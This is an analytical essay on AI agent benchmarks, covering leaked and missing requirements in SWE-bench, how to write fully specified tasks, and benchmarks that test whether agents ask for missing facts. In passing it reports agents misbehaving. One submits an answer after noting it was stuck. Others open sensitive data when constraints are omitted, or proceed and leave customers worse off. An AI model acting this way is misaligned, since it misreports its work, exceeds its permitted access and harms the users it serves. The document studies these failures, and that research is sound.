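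Up to five experts then attempted each question. Anthropic checked the questions that none of them had solved and removed four malformed ones. Experts had solved 76 of the 99 questions left in the set. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 30 percent on the other 23, so at least some of those are solvable. If no person or model ever solves the rest, nobody will know whether they are hard or impossible.

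### Both errors in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark from 2023, uses questions that were written for another purpose. The agent gets a bug report or feature request from a real software project and must change the code to address it. The grader then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. The people who wrote the reports were talking to colleagues, so they had no reason to withhold ideas for a fix or to list every detail that a test might check.

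*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) examined 251 solutions that had passed all the tests, produced by an agent based on GPT-4. For 82 of them (33 percent), the report or the comments below it contained the solution. In one case, the report included the exact code needed. The paper found the same problem in 37 of 112 passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Screening for clarity would not remove such reports and might favour them, since a report that contains the solution makes it clear what its author wants.

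Fewer than 82 leaks may have reached the agent. Aleithan and colleagues write that models receive the comments as well as the report, whereas OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) states that they receive only the original report. We also cannot tell from this count how many of these tasks the agent could have solved without the leak. To find out, someone would have to delete the solution from each report and run the agent again.

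OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found the opposite error, in which task descriptions leave out what the tests require. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the audited tasks. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation that the description did not require, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that it did not mention. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the unaudited tasks may contain more.

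In one example, a user asks for a diagram tool to display the types programmers have written in their code. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the request doesn't mention, so a working solution that gives the function a different name fails. Adding the name to the prompt would have fixed this without explaining how to read the types. In another example, the developers had fixed three faults at once. The task describes only one, but the tests check all three.

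Unstated requirements also favor models that have seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not clearly specified in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A more capable model that had never seen that version could easily have failed.

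Missing detail can also make a pass hard to interpret. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 77 solutions that passed the tests but looked suspicious. The researchers judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51 because the issue reports lacked enough detail about what the user wanted.

OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating from another audit that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The best models had already passed 80.3 percent of the 731 public tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement.

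### The timetable request, rewritten

The fully specified timetable request asked how much the new timetable changed mean delay "compared with the same months of 2025". That phrase fixes the dates, but it could also lead a reader to subtract one year's mean from the other's and answer 2. This version defines the target better:

> The new timetable began on the Coast and Valley lines on 2 March 2026. Over March to May 2026, by how many minutes did it change the mean delay on those lines, compared with what the mean would have been under the old timetable? Delay means minutes late at the final stop. Count early trains as zero, leave out cancelled ones, and weight every train equally. Answer with one number, negative if the timetable reduced delays.

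The correct answer is −1. The request now defines an effect in plain words, as a statistician would understand it, so a reader without statistical training knows to estimate the same quantity. It does not mention the lines that kept the old timetable or include any instruction to subtract.

The phrase about the old timetable hints that comparing the two years may not be enough, but it belongs in the specification because some competent readers would accept −2 without it. The agent still has to find a way to estimate delays under a timetable that nobody ran.

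The author also has to decide whether to accept answers from other sound methods. The agent that used weather records estimated a reduction of 1.3 minutes. A grader that accepts anything from −1.4 to −0.6 would pass that answer and still reject the two obvious mistakes, −2 and 0. The author could instead add "Use only the attached file", but this would restrict the agent's choice of method. If the simple comparison had given −1.2 instead of −2, any range that included both −1 and the weather estimate would also have included that wrong answer, and the author would have had to use different data or restrict the method.

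Engineering works closed some of the unchanged lines, so the author should calculate the answer both with and without the closed lines. If both results fall inside the accepted range, the prompt doesn't need to mention the closures. If only one does, the author should check whether an expert could tell from the file which lines are suitable. If so, choosing them is a fair part of the task. Otherwise, the prompt or the file has to supply the missing information.

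Two statisticians who have not seen the intended method should then write graders from the prompt alone. They might disagree about the accepted range, or about a point the author overlooked, such as trains with no recorded arrival time. Either disagreement is easy to resolve before any agent attempts the question.

### Publishing the prompts and measuring the gap

Readers can judge a benchmark's questions only if they can see them. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found shortcomings in how all ten reported their results. Benchmark makers should publish their complete prompts, as laboratories should when they announce a discovery.

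Published questions can end up in training data. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. As a compromise, Li and Ho published ten problems in full, gave 50 others to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and kept 69 private. The published problems show readers what the prompts are like, but they all come from the group that outside experts had reviewed, so they may be clearer than the rest.

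Running two or more versions of each prompt shows how much the guidance contributes. Lieret and colleagues did this with the same 684 bugs and the same tests, and printed the exact prompts. These are the percentages of bugs that two models fixed:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| Lines to change | 19.2 | 10.7 |
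| Users' reports of the bugs | 75.3 | 36.8 |
| Reports and lines | 78.1 | 43.8 |
| Reports and lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3 | 82.9 |

Knowing what was wrong helped the agents far more than knowing where to look. Sol fixed about twice as many bugs as Luna when the prompt contained only the reports, but Luna came close to Sol with the most help. The last row also uses separate runs, so the agent no longer has to keep track of many bugs at once. A tester should compare that row with the one above to measure the effect of separate runs, and not treat the whole rise from 4.8 to 87.3 percent as a guidance gap.

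Whether the reports count as guidance depends on what the tester wants to claim. If the claim is that an agent can fix bugs people have reported, the report is part of the specification. But a report is guidance when the tester wants to claim that the agent can look after a project unsupervised, because it supplies the hardest part of that work. The author should write down the claim before sorting the prompt into specification and guidance.

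The guidance gap also needs a margin of error. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once with guidance and once without, and the results are:

| | Passes without guidance | Fails without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with guidance** | 50 | 20 |
| **Fails with guidance** | 8 | 22 |

The scores are 70 and 58 percent, so the gap is 12 points. Only the 28 tasks with different results affect it. If b tasks pass only with guidance, c pass only without it, and n is the total, the gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately:

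√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(28 − 1.44)/100, or about 5.2 points. The 95 percent interval extends about twice that far on either side of the difference, from roughly 2 to 22 points. If the tester had treated the two scores as coming from different sets of tasks, the interval would have run from about −1 to 25 points and included zero.

With several runs per prompt, a tester can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results. Li and Ho do this for their pass rates by drawing problems at random, allowing repeats, and then drawing runs within each problem. They repeat this 20,000 times. To bootstrap the guidance gap, the tester should draw both versions of a task together, and do the same for tasks that share material. The 684 bugs in the SWE-sweep comparison come from only 20 projects, so the tester should draw whole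 projects. Treating each bug as independent would probably make the result look more certain than it is.

If results differ between prompts as often as in the example, a margin of 5 points would take about 400 tasks. CompMat-Bench has 52 tasks whose prompts differ, which would give a margin of about 14 points. A tester who found no gap on so few tasks could not rule out that guidance had added 10 points to the score.

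## Letting the agent ask for what is missing

A question writer can leave a fact out of the prompt on purpose and give the agent somebody to ask. This is closer to ordinary work, where people forget to mention things, and it tests whether the agent notices what is missing and asks about it. If the timetable request says to leave out cancelled trains, an agent that would have asked about them scores the same as one that would not. A complete prompt can therefore hide a limit of the agent even if it contains no method guidance.

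The missing fact has to be one that only the user knows, such as whether the analyst has decided to count Sundays. The start date of the new timetable would not qualify, because the agent can find it in the file, where the scheduled times change on 2 March. Asking for it would waste the analyst's time.

Removing facts from a task is a good test of whether agents notice gaps only if they can't find or guess those facts. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and let agents ask for it. On its programming tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points by asking and solved 91 percent, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 percent of the incomplete tasks and gained nothing from being able to ask. It evidently didn't need many of the missing details, so its score is weak evidence about whether it notices gaps that it can't fill.

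### Gaps in software and database tasks

HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, tries to make asking the only way to succeed. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, describe 300 tasks. Half are programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half come from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers a question by writing a database query. Specialists placed three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task:

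| Kind of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A request to count "quick pit stops" without saying how quick |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | "Countries in the Middle East", which people define differently |
| Contradiction | 22% | A request about northern California schools that names southern ones |

The answers are in a separate registry that the agent cannot open. Specialists rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by searching the files or following common practice, such as using a standard port number. They kept a task only if the models they tried passed it at most 5 percent of the time without asking, and at least one model passed it close to 90 percent of the time when given all the answers.

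Agents usually discover the gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63 percent of the blockers when it could explore the databases, but 11 percent when it could only read the database requests. An agent that asks all its questions at the beginning will therefore miss most of the blockers.

Asking about everything is not a good strategy either. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of incomplete programming requests, found that extra questions often brought no improvement or made results worse, partly because the answers added irrelevant material. HiL-Bench therefore uses a score called Ask-F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that are about a blocker:

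Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the timetable request leaves out four things that only the analyst knows. The agent asks five questions. Three resolve different gaps, one asks for the start date, which is already in the file, and one is irrelevant. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4, so its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays low if either measure is low. In an example from Elfeki and colleagues, an agent resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80 percent but its precision is only 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent, whereas an ordinary average would be 44 percent.

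### What happened when agents had to ask

These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the answers in the prompt and then with a tool for asking:

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 38 | 69 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 34 | 88 | 7 |
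| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86 | 17 | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87 | 5 | 72 | 3 |

The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more gaps, but sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

One unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task, so these scores make the agents look worse at noticing gaps than they were. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 62 percent of the blockers in the database tasks, which have about four each. If it had an independent 62 percent chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in about 15 percent of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts on 38 percent of tasks, which is exactly its score. The same calculation gives Gemini's score of 34 percent. The match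 is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out all other mistakes, and it gives less than 1 percent for the GPT models. But it shows how an agent can find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* showed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, since the leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 percent while the text beside it still gives 24. Developers can also train models to ask. Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalised irrelevant ones. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

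### Telling the agent to ask

The prompt can supply this ability too. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With their normal settings, Codex solved 7 percent of the tasks and Claude Code 3 percent. The researchers then added instructions on when and how to ask, and a tool for asking. With the best version for each program, Codex reached 53 percent and Claude Code 15 percent.

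The version that worked for Codex required it to ask and included the warning "you will fail this task if you do not ask". Claude Code reached only 12 percent with this version. It responded better when the instructions stopped it from relying on answers it had inferred from the code. Neither program came close to the score it had achieved with full information.

These instructions are another way the questioner helps the agent. They warn it that information is missing, which is part of what it would otherwise have to notice itself. The warning is true of HiL-Bench because Scale removed tasks that agents could pass without asking, but it is false for a complete request. A company could build the warning into its product, but users who had written complete requests would then get needless questions. HiL-Bench is poorly suited to measuring this problem because Ask-F1 is calculated only from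 tasks with gaps. Testers could also give agents complete tasks with the same instructions and tool, and count how often they ask questions.

### What agents do instead of asking

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) covers more ways of leaving information out. It contains six incomplete versions of each of 48 fully specified tasks, 288 in all. In each version, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints are vague or missing. One complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. Its vague version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal only says where the file is.

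They tested five models in four agent programs. Agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs on the complete tasks, where success means finishing the task without breaking a rule. On the incomplete versions, the percentages were:

| What was unclear | Success when vague | Success when missing | Asked when vague | Asked when missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 31.8 |
| Context | 27.8 | 19.4 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
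| Constraints | 33.7 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Even with no goal, agents asked for the missing information in fewer than a third of runs. Runs of GLM-5.3 in Codex suggest what they did instead. When the goal was missing, the agent broke no rules but didn't finish the task in most runs, and it asked a question in only about half of those. When the context was vague, it consulted irrelevant sources in about three quarters of the runs examined. When the constraints were missing, it usually finished the task but opened sensitive data along the way, which happened in 95 percent of runs.

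The zero for missing constraints is weak evidence that agents fail to notice gaps. In one task, the agent has to find meeting times, and the complete request forbids it to open protected files. The version without constraints drops this rule and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which includes those files, but the grader still applies the original rule. An agent has little reason to ask for permission when the prompt encourages it to go ahead, so this result is better evidence that users should state their restrictions.

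The agent program also affected how often agents asked questions. On incomplete tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47 percent of its runs with a program called NullClaw, but in only 3 percent with another called OpenClaw. Codex ran in a non-interactive mode, which may have discouraged questions.

Sometimes an agent can reasonably state an assumption and carry on, rather than ask or guess silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, has a separate category for agents that do this. An agent that writes "I have included Sundays" lets the analyst correct it in a few words, as in chat. Stating the assumption may be better than waiting for a reply when the calculation takes a minute, but worse when a wrong assumption would waste a day or cause damage.

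### From a complete brief to the client's request

*FDE-GYM* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), also from October, tests agents on work where the client may have asked for the wrong thing. FDE stands for forward-deployed engineer, someone who works inside a customer's organisation to make software useful there. In one task, a vice president of a drilling company wants a daily summary email and a chat box. The company's actual problem is a script that wrongly blames a contractor for some of the downtime, so the contractor disputes the claims and the company's credits are suspended. The vice president has said that this system is outside the project.

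Each of the 20 original tasks has instructions at four levels, while the files, the people the agent can contact and the grader stay the same. A score of 0 means no improvement for the customer, and a score of 1 means the result matches a solution written by experts. The benchmark then subtracts a penalty for contacting people.

| Model | Problem and rules stated | Only problem stated | Vague request | Client's original request |
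|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Small 4 | −0.07 | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.31 |

For the top three models, withholding the rules lowered the average score by 0.28, and replacing the stated problem with the client's request lowered it by only another 0.04. The second drop may be larger, since its 95 percent interval extends to 0.14. Yang and colleagues had expected agents to struggle most with working out the real problem.

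Withholding the rules tests searching as well as asking, because some of the relevant facts are in the customer's documents and data. The 0.28 drop also includes penalties for asking questions. The three models asked more when they didn't have the rules, and the extra penalties account for roughly 0.11 to 0.14 of the drop. The people who wrote the tasks set the penalties, and the agents did not know about them.

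Over all 95 tasks, which include variants of the original 20, the three leading models asked 10 to 12 questions per task when given the client's request. They obtained 72 to 85 percent of the important facts that people held. Mistral Small 4 asked fewer than one question per task and obtained 6 percent. It went ahead with the tasks anyway, and on 51 of the 95 it left the customer worse off than before, even without counting the charge for contacting people.

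Obtaining every important fact did not ensure a good solution. The three leading models did so in 73 cases, but their solutions reached 0.8, before charges, in only 27 of them. A tester who saw only the final score might blame the models' questions when the fault lay in their engineering.

### When the simulated user says too much

Most of these tests use a program to play the user, because this is cheaper and easier to repeat than hiring people. If the program supplies the missing facts without being asked, the prompt is effectively complete again, and the agent no longer has to notice that something is missing.

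*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how often this happens, using GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and seven different models as the user. Each simulated user was instructed to withhold facts until the agent asked for them. One still began a conversation by giving its name and phone number, which the agent was supposed to collect. Revealing information too early was the most common fault, with 480 cases.

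When users revealed facts early, the agent's pass rate changed by only about 4 points on average, rising in some groups of tasks and falling in others. But in successful conversations with these users, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions for the same credit. The same agent's average score also ranged from 64 to 80 percent depending on the simulated user.

Real people are less helpful than simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 human participants and found the simulated ones "excessively cooperative", so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. But in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance only on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

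### Limiting what the user reveals

The simulated user in HiL-Bench can give only fixed replies. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers, and the agent receives either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve at most one blocker, and overly broad questions get no answer.

This keeps the user from giving too much away, but it also penalises some sensible questions. "Is there anything else I should know?" is a good question for a colleague, but here it would probably lower the agent's precision. The model also makes mistakes. In a validation test, it recognised 91 percent of relevant questions. At that rate, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would have at least one rejected on about 31 percent of tasks. The agent could rephrase the question, but it might also believe the reply and move on, whereas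 a colleague who didn't understand would usually say so.

FDE-Gym allows more varied behaviour. Its scripts fix what each of more than 130 simulated people knows, what they are wrong about and when they will share information. Some want to see evidence first, some lose patience and some are away that week. A small model matches the agent's question to a topic but can't add to the script. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less predictable, since they change their minds or answer a different question from the one asked.

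AM-Bench avoids the problem by never replying to agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replace the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with its average on the complete version of the task. This raises the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal is missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when constraints are missing, because agents rarely asked in those runs. These estimates assume that one reply would restore everything the prompt left out, and they can't show whether the agent would have used the reply well.

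A strict script can still give away the method if one of its answers contains it. In the timetable task, the simulated analyst should answer when the agent asks whether Sundays count, but should say they don't know when it asks how to separate the timetable's effect from everything else that changed. If the analyst is scripted to suggest subtracting the change on the other lines, the agent gets credit for asking a good question and also for a plan it didn't find. Some real users could give that answer, so a test meant to represent them may include it, but the tester should then record it as method guidance.
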